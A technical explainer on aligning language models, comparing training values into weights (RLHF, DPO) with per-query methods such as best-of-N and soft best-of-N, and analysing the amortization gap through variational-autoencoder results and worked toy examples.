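# Amortized and per-query alignment of language models: what it costs to train values into the weights

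## Two ways to make a language model follow chosen values

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers who turn one into an assistant want its replies to reflect values they have chosen, such as truthfulness or harmlessness. Researchers call this task alignment, and there are broadly two ways to do it. One is to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that later replies come out as wanted with no further effort. The other is to leave the weights alone and do extra work on each reply as the model produces it. Both can aim at exactly the same result, and the mathematics used to show this also provides a measure of how far either one falls short.

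### Policies and reward models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over replies y. The reference model, written π0, is the policy before alignment.

Developers usually make the reference model by supervised fine-tuning. They take a model trained to predict web text, collect prompts with good replies, and train the model to imitate those replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers seldom stop there because good demonstrations are expensive and, for a quality like tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct reply to imitate. People find it much easier to compare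 two replies than to write an ideal one.

Such comparisons are the training data for a reward model, a network that gives any prompt x and reply y a score r(x,y). In one pair from the survey, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The human judge preferred the second reply. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which people prefer y1 to y2 with probability σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y1 scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the data don't determine their absolute level.

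In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then writes replies to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's early recipe for InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples to imitate, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Recipes have grown since. Several laboratories now train a group of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then use them to teach one final model, so the result is still a single set of weights. The final model writes its own replies and learns from the specialists' assessment of them.

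### The target distribution

Expected reward alone is a poor training objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy which maximizes it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward model. They grant that there is a case for wanting only the best output in translation or summarization, but answer that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty.

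The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the move:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

This is the average, over replies drawn from π, of the logarithm of how much more probable π makes them than π0 does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. People speak of it as a distance, loosely, since swapping the two distributions changes the value. For one prompt the objective is then

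J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π‖π0)

that is, expected reward minus λ times the divergence. The number λ sets the price of departing from the reference model (many papers write β or τ for it).

Finding the best policy takes only a little algebra. Write both terms as one sum over replies and take out a factor of −λ:

J(π) = −λ · Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Call its sum Z(x) = Σ_y π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, the target distribution:

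π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Putting this back into the objective leaves

J(π) = λ·log Z(x) − λ·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π equals π*. So the target distribution π* is the unique optimum, and every other policy scores lower by exactly λ times its divergence from π*.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces this result to work in information theory from the 1960s and 1970s. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing replies, derives it for a single fixed prompt, which shows that the best distribution for one prompt doesn't depend on any other prompt. Prompts interfere with one another only when one set of weights has to serve them all.

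As a toy example of the formula, suppose a user describes a wild mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat, and only three replies are possible.

| Reply | π0 | Reward | exp(r/λ) at λ = 1 | π* at λ = 1 | π* at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it looks fine." | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| "I can't tell." | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| "I can't tell. Have an expert check it first." | 0.10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

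At λ = 1, Z is 0.60×1 + 0.30×2.72 + 0.10×7.39, or about 2.15, and dividing each product by Z gives the fifth column. The objective is log 2.15, or about 0.77, at the target and 0.50 for the unchanged reference model. A policy that always gave the third reply would get the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for an objective of about −0.30. Adding five points to all three rewards would multiply every product and Z by the same factor and leave the target unchanged, so it does not matter that pairwise data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

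The dangerous reply keeps a probability of 0.28 in that column. A method that matched this target exactly would still tell more than a quarter of such users to go ahead. Only a different reward or a smaller λ would lower that probability, and a smaller λ relies more on a reward model that may be wrong. A hard rule can be enforced more cleanly by scoring each reply 1 if it obeys the rule and 0 if not, and letting λ shrink towards zero. The target then becomes the reference model with the rule-breaking replies removed. Here that would leave the two cautious replies with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

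Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. This reading is useful because it separates two jobs, each of which can fail. The first is to specify the wanted behaviour by choosing the reward and λ. The people who supply the comparisons agree with one another only about 70% of the time (68% and 72% in two early projects that the paper cites), so the reward is a proxy for what anyone wants. The second is to produce replies that follow the target once it is set, and the two routes do this differently.

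### One target, two routes

The target distribution has an exact formula, but computing it requires Z(x), a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, so any practical method has to approximate. Statisticians have long had two families of techniques for distributions they can write down but not compute, and Korbak and colleagues match each to a style of alignment. Variational inference searches for the weights whose distribution is closest to the target, and RLHF with a KL penalty does this. Sampling methods draw from a distribution that is easier to sample from and correct the draws without building the target itself, for example by discarding an unacceptable reply and generating another.

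On the first route, then, developers train one network πθ, where θ stands for its weights, to come close to π* on average over a large collection of prompts. RLHF does this by trial and error. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, gets there by turning the formula round. Solved for the reward, it reads

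r(x,y) = λ·log[π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + λ·log Z(x)

The Z(x) terms cancel when comparing two replies to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In this article, amortized alignment means the first route, whichever training algorithm is used.

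The second route, per-query alignment, leaves π0 unchanged and approximates π* separately for each prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sorts these methods by when scoring happens. Some generate several complete replies and return the one with the highest score (best-of-N). Others adjust the probability of each next token during generation.

Training a model towards a target and sampling from that target at answer time can give different results. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compared the two methods on models with 3 billion parameters, using a target that makes a model's likely answers even more likely. Sampling from that target could compete with reinforcement learning on an actual task reward, but training the weights towards sharper distributions of the same kind was highly unstable. This shows that the difficulty can come from the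 method, though the evidence covers only one kind of target on small models.

### What "amortize" means here

To amortize a cost is to spread it out, as when a printer counts a small part of the price of a press against each book. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the technical use of the word to variational inference, where researchers had to solve a similar optimization problem for every data point. They trained a network to predict each solution from its data point instead of solving every problem from scratch. The training takes a lot of computation but happens once, and each later prediction takes very little. In Amos's example, a model of handwritten digits, the trained network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them individually to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

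Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write that fine-tuning "amortizes this computation into the generator's weights", where "this computation" is the search for high-scoring replies. They say that training takes more computation at the start but saves search on many later inputs, while per-query methods must search every time but can use a new scorer without retraining the model.

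Amos defines a fully amortized model as one that goes straight from a problem to an answer, without using the objective after training. An RLHF model works this way, since nothing checks at answer time whether its reply would score well. A semi-amortized model makes a first guess and then uses the objective to improve it. Amos says full amortization tends to work best when solutions are predictable, the space of solutions is fairly small and the range of problems is not too wide. A general-purpose assistant has to respond to whatever people type, so it seems to be a hard case on at least the last two counts.

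### Sorting the techniques

Surveys usually divide the field into training-time and inference-time alignment, as *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) does. The division is useful, but it conflates where the values are stored with when the computation happens.

| Technique | Where the values sit | When the computation happens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, DPO | In the policy's weights | Once, in training |
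| Best-of-N, token-by-token guidance | In a separate scorer, usually a reward model | For every reply |
| System prompt | In a text outside the weights | Once, when someone writes it; the model then reads it in every conversation |
| Steering vector | In a stored list of numbers added to the model's internal activations | Once, when someone finds the vector; adding it to each reply costs almost nothing |

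The last two rows don't fit neatly into either category, so this article treats them as a third case, fixed steering. Steering vectors leave the weights unchanged, and *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), for instance, classifies them as an inference-time method. But the same vector is used for every query, just as the same weights are, and the method doesn't search for the best reply to each query.

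Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has values both in its weights and in a system prompt. In January 2026 the company published a "constitution" that describes the character it wants the model to have. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses, which puts those values into the weights. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* describes the prompt that the company's own apps put at the start of every conversation, which also encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not reach developers who use the model through its programming interface. The constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the system prompt published for Opus 4.5, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*.

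Some techniques have features of both rows. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) discusses RE-Control, which also edits activations but uses a small trained network to compute the edit from the model's current internal state, so it belongs with the per-query methods. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes emulated fine-tuning, in which a pair of models, one aligned and one not, scores every token while a third, unaligned model writes the reply. The values are still trained into weights, but not into those of the model writing the reply. The same is true of any method that relies on a learned reward model, because developers have trained that model on human preferences, and per-query alignment inherits its errors.

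## What the amortization gap is and how it applies to alignment

A single trained network is somewhat less accurate than the many separate optimizations it replaces. Researchers first measured this loss of accuracy on variational autoencoders, small models of images whose training objective has the same form as the alignment objective J(π). Their way of dividing the loss of accuracy into parts also applies to language models, though their numbers don't.

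### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each image x as generated from a few hidden numbers z, called the latent variable. For a handwritten digit, z might capture which digit it is, how far it slants and how thick the stroke is. The model learns these features without labels. It draws z from a simple distribution p(z), usually a bell curve centred on zero. A network called the decoder then turns z into a probability distribution over images, p(x|z). Multiplying p(z) by p(x|z) gives the joint probability p(x,z).

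Often one has the image and wants to know which values of z could have produced it. The answer is the posterior:

p(z|x) = p(x,z) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x,z) dz

The denominator is a sum or integral over every possible z. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains that a computer can add up the terms when z takes a small number of values, but generally can't compute the integral exactly when the latent variables are continuous and the decoder is a neural network. Variational inference therefore uses an approximation q(z) from a convenient family of distributions. A common choice is the factorized Gaussian, in which each latent number follows its own bell curve, independently of the others. Describing one with 50 latent numbers takes only 50 means and 50 variances.

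To find a good q, one maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

L[q] = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z)]

Writing p(x,z) as p(z|x)·p(x) and rearranging gives

log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q(z)‖p(z|x))

Since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed log p(x), which statisticians call the log evidence. Because log p(x) doesn't depend on q, changing q to raise the ELBO reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO uses the joint probability, which is easy to compute, instead of the posterior, so raising it brings q closer to the posterior even when the posterior is unknown. These quantities are measured in nats because the logarithms are natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

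A VAE amortizes this maximization with a second network, the encoder, which maps each image directly to the means and variances instead of running a new maximization for it.

### Splitting the loss in two

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, asked how much of the distance between log p(x) and the ELBO comes from the choice of family and how much from the encoder. Let q be the encoder's output for an image and q* the best member of the family for that image. Then

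log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap. It equals KL(q*‖p(z|x)), the loss that remains because no factorized Gaussian matches the posterior exactly. The second is the amortization gap, the further loss from using the encoder's output instead of optimizing q for this image. Neither gap can be negative, because a KL divergence is never negative and q* by definition has the lowest loss in the family.

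Measuring the gaps requires three numbers per image. The encoder gives L[q] directly. To get L[q*], Cremer and colleagues ignored the encoder, started from the prior p(z), and adjusted the means and variances by gradient ascent for that one image. They stopped when the ELBO, averaged over blocks of 100 steps, had not improved for ten blocks in a row. For log p(x), they ran two sampling estimators, both of which tend to underestimate it, and took the higher result. A check on simulated data suggested that the better estimator was within 0.1 nats of the truth for the two easier datasets and within 1 nat for the hardest. Because the whole procedure is slow, they applied it to only 1,000 images from each of the easier datasets and 100 from the hardest.

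The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a version of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) with each colour channel reduced to on or off, which leaves three bits per pixel. These are the results in nats for the factorized Gaussian, on images from the training set:

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total | Share due to amortization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
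| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 | 58% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 | 72% |

The encoder accounted for more of the loss on harder images. A more flexible family of distributions helped less than one might expect. On 3-bit CIFAR, it cut the approximation gap from 14.75 to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was 42.12, so the total gap only fell to 43.72. These figures may understate the amortization gap, because the encoder looks better than it is if the per-image search misses the true optimum.

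The approximation gap was so modest because the decoder trains alongside the encoder and, as Cremer and colleagues found, learns to have posteriors that the chosen family can fit. Larger decoders did this better. On MNIST, the approximation gap was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers, 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. In the standard setup for aligning a language model, however, the reference model and the reward model fix the target before training starts, so it doesn't shift to suit the network.

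### Larger encoders and new images

Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units per hidden layer reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. Cremer and colleagues also kept a trained decoder fixed and gave it an encoder with no hidden layers, which could compute only linear functions of the image. The approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap 43.22. Switching this encoder to a more flexible family of distributions reduced the amortization gap to about 13. The extra parameters that describe the richer family evidently compensated for some of the encoder's limitations, so an improvement that researchers credit to a better family may actually be an improvement in amortization.

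The results so far are for images the encoder trained on. To test new ones, Cremer and colleagues trained several models on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and measured both gaps on samples of training and held-out images. The approximation gap was about the same on both, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model. On held-out images, the model with a larger encoder had about the same log p(x) as a model with a flexible family but a clearly lower ELBO, because its encoder had become too specialized to the training set. They add that this does no harm when speed isn't important, since one can skip the encoder at test time and optimize for each new image, which is a small-scale version of the per-query route.

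Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) went further in *Amortized Inference Regularization* and argued for restricting the encoder. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, and another caps the size of its weights. Both encourage the encoder to output similar posteriors for similar images. For the noise method, they prove that even an optimal encoder with unlimited capacity would output a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training images, and that more noise widens the neighbourhood.

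They tested this on three fairly small datasets, where overfitting is a danger. With a half-strength version of the noise method, the total gap on held-out images fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on a set of object silhouettes. On OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. The estimated log p(x) of held-out images improved on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 1.0 nats. Too much restriction made the results worse again, as the models began to underfit.

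Cremer and colleagues had seen a large encoder widen the held-out gap without harming the decoder, but Shu and colleagues found that it could harm both. On MNIST, their larger encoder widened the gap from 8.54 to 11.32 nats and lowered log p(x) by 0.5. This disagreement hardly matters for alignment, because the decoder has no counterpart there that learns during training. Both groups agree on the point that does matter for alignment, which is that extra capacity can shrink the amortization gap on training examples and widen it on new ones. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how much training data there is for a network of a given size.

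*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) calls the held-out loss the amortized inference generalization gap. It is the difference between the ELBO with the best q for each data point and the ELBO with the trained encoder, averaged over the true data distribution. The paper attributes the gap to the encoder overfitting its training set.

An encoder can also share its weights less rigidly across inputs. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) added a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input, still in a single pass. They tested it on artificial data with the decoder fixed to the process that generated the data, so any improvement had to come from the encoder. The ELBO rose from −7.83 to −6.36. An ordinary encoder with the same total of 68 parameters reached only −6.84, and needed about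 116 to match the adaptive one. These networks are tiny, but the result suggests that the amortization gap depends on how a network shares its weights as well as how many it has. Semi-amortized autoencoders, described in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019), instead refine the encoder's output for each input.

### The same split for a language model

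To carry the split over to alignment, put the prompt in place of the image and the reply in place of the latent variable.

| Variational autoencoder | Language model |
|---|---|
| Image x | Prompt x |
| Latent variable z | Reply y |
| Joint probability p(x,z) | π0(y\|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ) |
| Evidence p(x) | Z(x) |
| Posterior p(z\|x) | Target distribution π*(y\|x) |
| Encoder q(z\|x) | Trained policy πθ(y\|x) |
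| ELBO L[q] | J(πθ)/λ |

The last row follows from the others. Substituting the right-hand entries into the definition of the ELBO gives E_π[r/λ + log π0 − log π], which is the expected reward divided by λ, minus the KL divergence from the reference model. Multiplying by λ gives J.

The training procedures match too. Kim and colleagues point out that one general way of computing the encoder's gradient is reinforcement learning with log[p(x,z)/q(z|x)] as the reward. In the language model's terms, that reward is r/λ − log(πθ/π0), the reward model's score with a penalty for departing from the reference model. RLHF uses the same quantity, up to the factor λ. (VAEs with Gaussian latent variables usually rely on another gradient estimator with less random error, which needs continuous variables and so doesn't work for text.)

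On prompt x, a trained policy falls short of the optimum, λ·log Z(x), by λ·KL(πθ‖π*). In the mushroom example, this shortfall was 0.27 for the unchanged reference model. To divide it in two, imagine that developers could train a separate copy of the network for this one prompt, and let θx be the weights that score highest on it. Then

λ·KL(πθ‖π*) = λ·KL(πθx‖π*) + λ·[KL(πθ‖π*) − KL(πθx‖π*)]

The first term on the right is the approximation gap, the loss that would remain even with weights fitted to x alone. The second is the amortization gap, the loss from using the same weights for every other prompt as well. Both are in units of reward, and dividing by λ converts them to nats. For a whole policy, each gap is averaged over prompts, so its size depends on which prompts are included. A model may have a small gap on the questions developers thought of and a large one on those users ask.

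The amortization gap is easier to estimate than the approximation gap. It equals J(πθx) − J(πθ), so the intractable Z(x) cancels. In principle, developers could copy the method of Cremer and colleagues. They would train a copy of the model further on a single prompt until J stops rising, record the improvement, and repeat this for a few hundred prompts. Estimating the approximation gap requires Z(x). Developers can estimate Z(x) by averaging exp(r/λ) over replies from the reference model, but if a few rare replies have very high rewards, a sample of ordinary size will probably miss them.

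*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) made this kind of measurement on policies that control simulated bodies. At each time step, these policies output the mean and spread of a distribution over movements. The researchers ran extra gradient ascent on those numbers and took the improvement in the objective as the amortization gap. In every environment tested, policies that refined their output over several iterations had smaller average gaps than policies that produced it in a single pass. The paper cautions that the objective relied on learned estimates of future reward, which may be biased. Developers who measured the gap with a learned reward model would have the same problem, because they would be measuring a gap in proxy reward.

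### A worked example with two prompts

Suppose an assistant gets only two questions, equally often: "Can dogs eat carrots?" and "Can dogs eat grapes?" It can reply only "Yes" or "No". The good reply is "Yes" for carrots and "No" for grapes, which are poisonous to dogs. A good reply earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. Let λ = 1, and let the reference model give each reply half the time.

For either question, Z = 0.5·e + 0.5 ≈ 1.859, so the optimum is log 1.859 ≈ 0.620. The target distribution assigns the good reply a probability of e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

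A policy that cannot distinguish the two questions says "Yes" to both with the same probability p. It answers the carrot question correctly with probability p and the grape question correctly with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is 0.5 for any p. Moving p away from one half only adds to the KL penalty, so the best such policy stays at 50/50 and scores 0.500, a shortfall of 0.120. Weights fitted to one question alone could reach the target exactly, so the approximation gap is zero and the entire 0.120 is amortization gap.

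Best-of-2 gives a bad reply only when both draws from the reference model are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it gives the good reply with probability 0.75. Its divergence from the reference model is 0.75·log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25·log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.131, and its objective is 0.75 − 0.131 ≈ 0.619. Two draws per question recover almost all of what the shared policy loses.

| Method | Probability of the good reply | KL from reference | Objective | Shortfall |
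|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that treats both questions alike | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Weights fitted to each question | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0.619 | 0.001 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.938 | 0.459 | 0.478 | 0.142 |
| Random choice among 2 draws, weighted by exp(r/λ) | 0.616 | 0.027 | 0.589 | 0.032 |
| Random choice among 4 draws, weighted by exp(r/λ) | 0.678 | 0.065 | 0.613 | 0.007 |

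The example favors best-of-2 because there are only two possible replies, the reference model already gives the good one half the time, and the scorer is never wrong. It also assumes that the scorer can tell carrots from grapes when the policy cannot. In practice the scorer is usually a trained network too, with one set of weights for all prompts. If it confused the two questions, it would give "Yes" the same score both times, and choosing between draws would not help on average. Per-query alignment avoids sharing weights across prompts in the step that picks the reply, but a learned reward model still shares its weights across them.

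### Errors outside the split

The last four rows of the table involve a source of error that doesn't appear in the analysis of autoencoders, because a per-query method with a limited number of draws also falls short of the target. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes the task as using N draws and their rewards to build a policy π_N close to the target. This policy's loss on a prompt is λ·KL(π_N‖π*), which is on the same scale as the trained policy's shortfall, so the two are directly comparable.

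How this loss changes with N depends on the sampler. Dai and Du describe the weighted choice in the bottom two rows, which returns each draw with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), and note that it converges to the target as N grows. In the example, its shortfall drops from 0.032 with two draws to 0.007 with four. Best-of-N, by contrast, happens to land almost on the target at N = 2, but at N = 4 it overshoots so far that it scores below the unchanged reference model. A dog owner would still prefer best-of-4, which is right 94% of the time. It scores badly only because λ = 1 imposes a heavy penalty for departing from the reference model, and that penalty makes sense when one doubts the reward.

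The reward is only a proxy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) attributes its errors to noisy human labels and to randomness in training the reward model. Suppose the proxy wrongly rewards "Yes" on the grape question. A policy that matches the resulting target exactly has no shortfall as measured by the proxy, but it scores 0.158 on that question by the true reward. Best-of-2 scores 0.119, and the unmodified reference model would have scored 0.500. The amortization gap and the sampler's error both measure distance from a target that may be wrong, so eliminating either does not correct the reward.

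### Where the analogy is weak

A factorized Gaussian is a very restricted family, which is why autoencoders have an approximation gap worth measuring. A language model is not restricted in that way. It writes the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, and as Kim and colleagues note of an older type of language model, this involves no independence assumptions at all. Any distribution over replies has that form. A network with billions of weights, trained on one prompt and nothing else, could probably get very close to almost any target for that prompt. The approximation gap is then nearly zero, and nearly the whole shortfall counts as amortization. (It might be larger when developers freeze the model and train only a small set of added weights.)

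This makes the amortization gap less informative than it is for autoencoders, because it lumps together several problems with different remedies. Three reference points help to separate them: θx, the best weights for each prompt on its own; θa, the best single set of weights for all the prompts users might send; and θt, the best single set for the limited collection of training prompts. With θ as the weights that training actually produced, and J averaged over users' prompts,

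amortization gap = [J(θx) − J(θa)] + [J(θa) − J(θt)] + [J(θt) − J(θ)]

The first bracket measures the effect of limited capacity, since no single setting of this network's weights works best for every prompt. The second measures poor generalization from the training prompts to other prompts. The third reflects incomplete training, and it can be negative because stopping early sometimes improves results on new prompts.

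The size of the total gap doesn't identify its cause. In the dog example, the unchanged reference model scores 0.500, the same as the best policy that can't tell the questions apart. A gap of 0.120 could therefore mean that the network is too small or that nobody has trained it yet. Suppose the network still can't tell the questions apart and the training set contains only the carrot question. Training raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.731 for both questions. The policy then scores 0.620 on carrots and 0.158 on grapes, an average of 0.389, and the gap grows to 0.231. Of this, 0.120 comes from limited capacity and 0.111 from poor generalization. Adding the grape question to the training set would remove the generalization part but not the capacity part.

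A larger network should reduce the first bracket but may increase the second, a tradeoff that the autoencoder studies found. Measuring the gap separately on training prompts and new prompts would help distinguish the two, since limited capacity and incomplete training widen the gap on both sets of prompts, while poor generalization widens it mainly on new ones.

The benchmark θx is also unrealistically strong. Suppose the prompt is to find the prime factors of a 300-digit number, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer. Weights fitted to that prompt alone could store the factors, while a network that has to handle every such number would need to work them out in a single pass. The resulting gap is enormous, but it comes more from the difficulty of the problem than from any fault in the training. A sampler would do no better. Dai and Du show that redrawing until a checker accepts the reply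 takes, on average, one divided by the reference model's probability of success, so a model that is right once in a billion attempts would need a billion draws. A large amortization gap is therefore not, by itself, a reason to switch to per-query alignment. The relevant comparison is between the trained policy's shortfall and the sampler's at a number of draws that someone is willing to run.

Finally, the split treats sharing weights as a pure loss because θx is by definition the best that the network can do on each prompt, as measured by the proxy reward. If a reward model makes scattered mistakes, weights fitted to each prompt would reproduce all of them. A policy that answers similar prompts alike might average some of them out, much as the restricted encoders of Shu and colleagues did better on new images by fitting each training example less closely. Part of the measured amortization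 gap would then come from avoiding the reward model's mistakes, which benefits the true reward. The size of that part depends on whether the mistakes are scattered or systematic, since averaging over similar prompts doesn't remove an error that they all share.

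## Steering each reply by sampling and search

Per-query methods differ in how closely their replies follow the target distribution π* and in how much text the model has to generate, and mostly discard, for each reply.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N generates N replies from the reference model, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring reply. A computer can process the N replies in parallel, so the user usually waits much less than N times as long as for a single reply.

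The output has a simple distribution. Let F(r) be the probability that a fresh reply from π0 scores below r. A particular reply y comes out when it is one of the N draws and the other N − 1 all score lower, so

π_N(y|x) = N·π0(y|x)·F(r(x,y))^(N−1)

This formula assumes ties are too rare to matter. Dai and Du point out that it has the same form as the target distribution. F^(N−1) equals exp((N−1)·log F), which is exp(r′/λ) with r′ = log F(r) and λ = 1/(N−1). Best-of-N therefore samples from the exact optimum of a KL-regularized problem whose reward is the logarithm of the reply's quantile (the share of the model's own replies that it beats) rather than its raw score. Drawing more replies lowers λ, from 1/3 at N = 4 to 1/63 at N = 64.

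Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) draw two consequences from this in *BOND*. Only the ranking of the replies matters, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale changes nothing. Because the logarithm is steep near zero, the method also does more to avoid bad replies than to find excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the logarithm by 0.69, as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

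The same formula gives the KL divergence from π0, which measures how far best-of-N moves the model. The divergence is the average of log(N·F^(N−1)) over the replies best-of-N returns. The average of log F over those replies is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. Many papers quoted this as the exact value, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound, because a real model can produce the same reply twice. For a finite set of replies with distinct scores, best-of-N returns y with probability equal to the N-th power of the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, minus the N-th power of the chance that it scores lower. In the mushroom example, where π0 gives the three replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are as follows.

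| N | log N − (N−1)/N | Exact KL, mushroom example | Chance of "Yes, it looks fine." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 13% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 0.03% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | practically 0 |

The exact divergence cannot exceed log 10 (about 2.30), its value when the model always gives the third reply, but the bound keeps growing with log N. Beirami and colleagues show that the difference between the bound and the exact divergence is at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely reply. The bound is therefore accurate for essay-length answers, where δ is tiny, but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers.

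They also prove that a best-of-N reply beats an ordinary one, as scored by the same reward, at most N/(N+1) of the time. That ceiling is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 98% for N = 64, so going from 16 samples to 64 raises it by only about four points.

### Soft best-of-N and rejection sampling

Soft best-of-N approximately samples from π* for the reward that developers specified, which best-of-N doesn't do because it ties λ to the number of draws and replaces the reward with its log-quantile. Soft best-of-N makes the weighted choice from the dog example, picking among N draws with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). It takes the same compute as best-of-N. A very large λ gives back the reference model, and as λ shrinks to zero the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

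Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove that its output converges to π* when rewards are bounded. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives the speed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

KL(π*‖π_N) ≤ sinh²(1/(2λ)) / N

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. (This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the shortfall, but either is zero only when the distributions match.) To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 3 draws at λ = 1, 132 at λ = 0.25 and about 55,000 at λ = 0.1. A developer who trusts the reward enough to want a small λ pays for it steeply.

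Having a smaller model write the candidates can reduce the computation needed. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) does this for mathematical reasoning. Because the candidates come from a small model πS instead of the large model π0, the method adds a correction, λ·log[π0(y|x)/πS(y|x)], to each reward before the weighted choice. The large model has to compute π0(y|x), but it can do so in a single pass over the finished text, which takes far less computation than writing one. If the chosen candidate's corrected reward falls below a threshold, the large model writes new candidates. The procedure runs on one reasoning step at a time, with a reward model that can score partial solutions. The number of candidates it needs grows with the mismatch between the two models, so it saves no computation when the small model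 seldom writes what the large model would.

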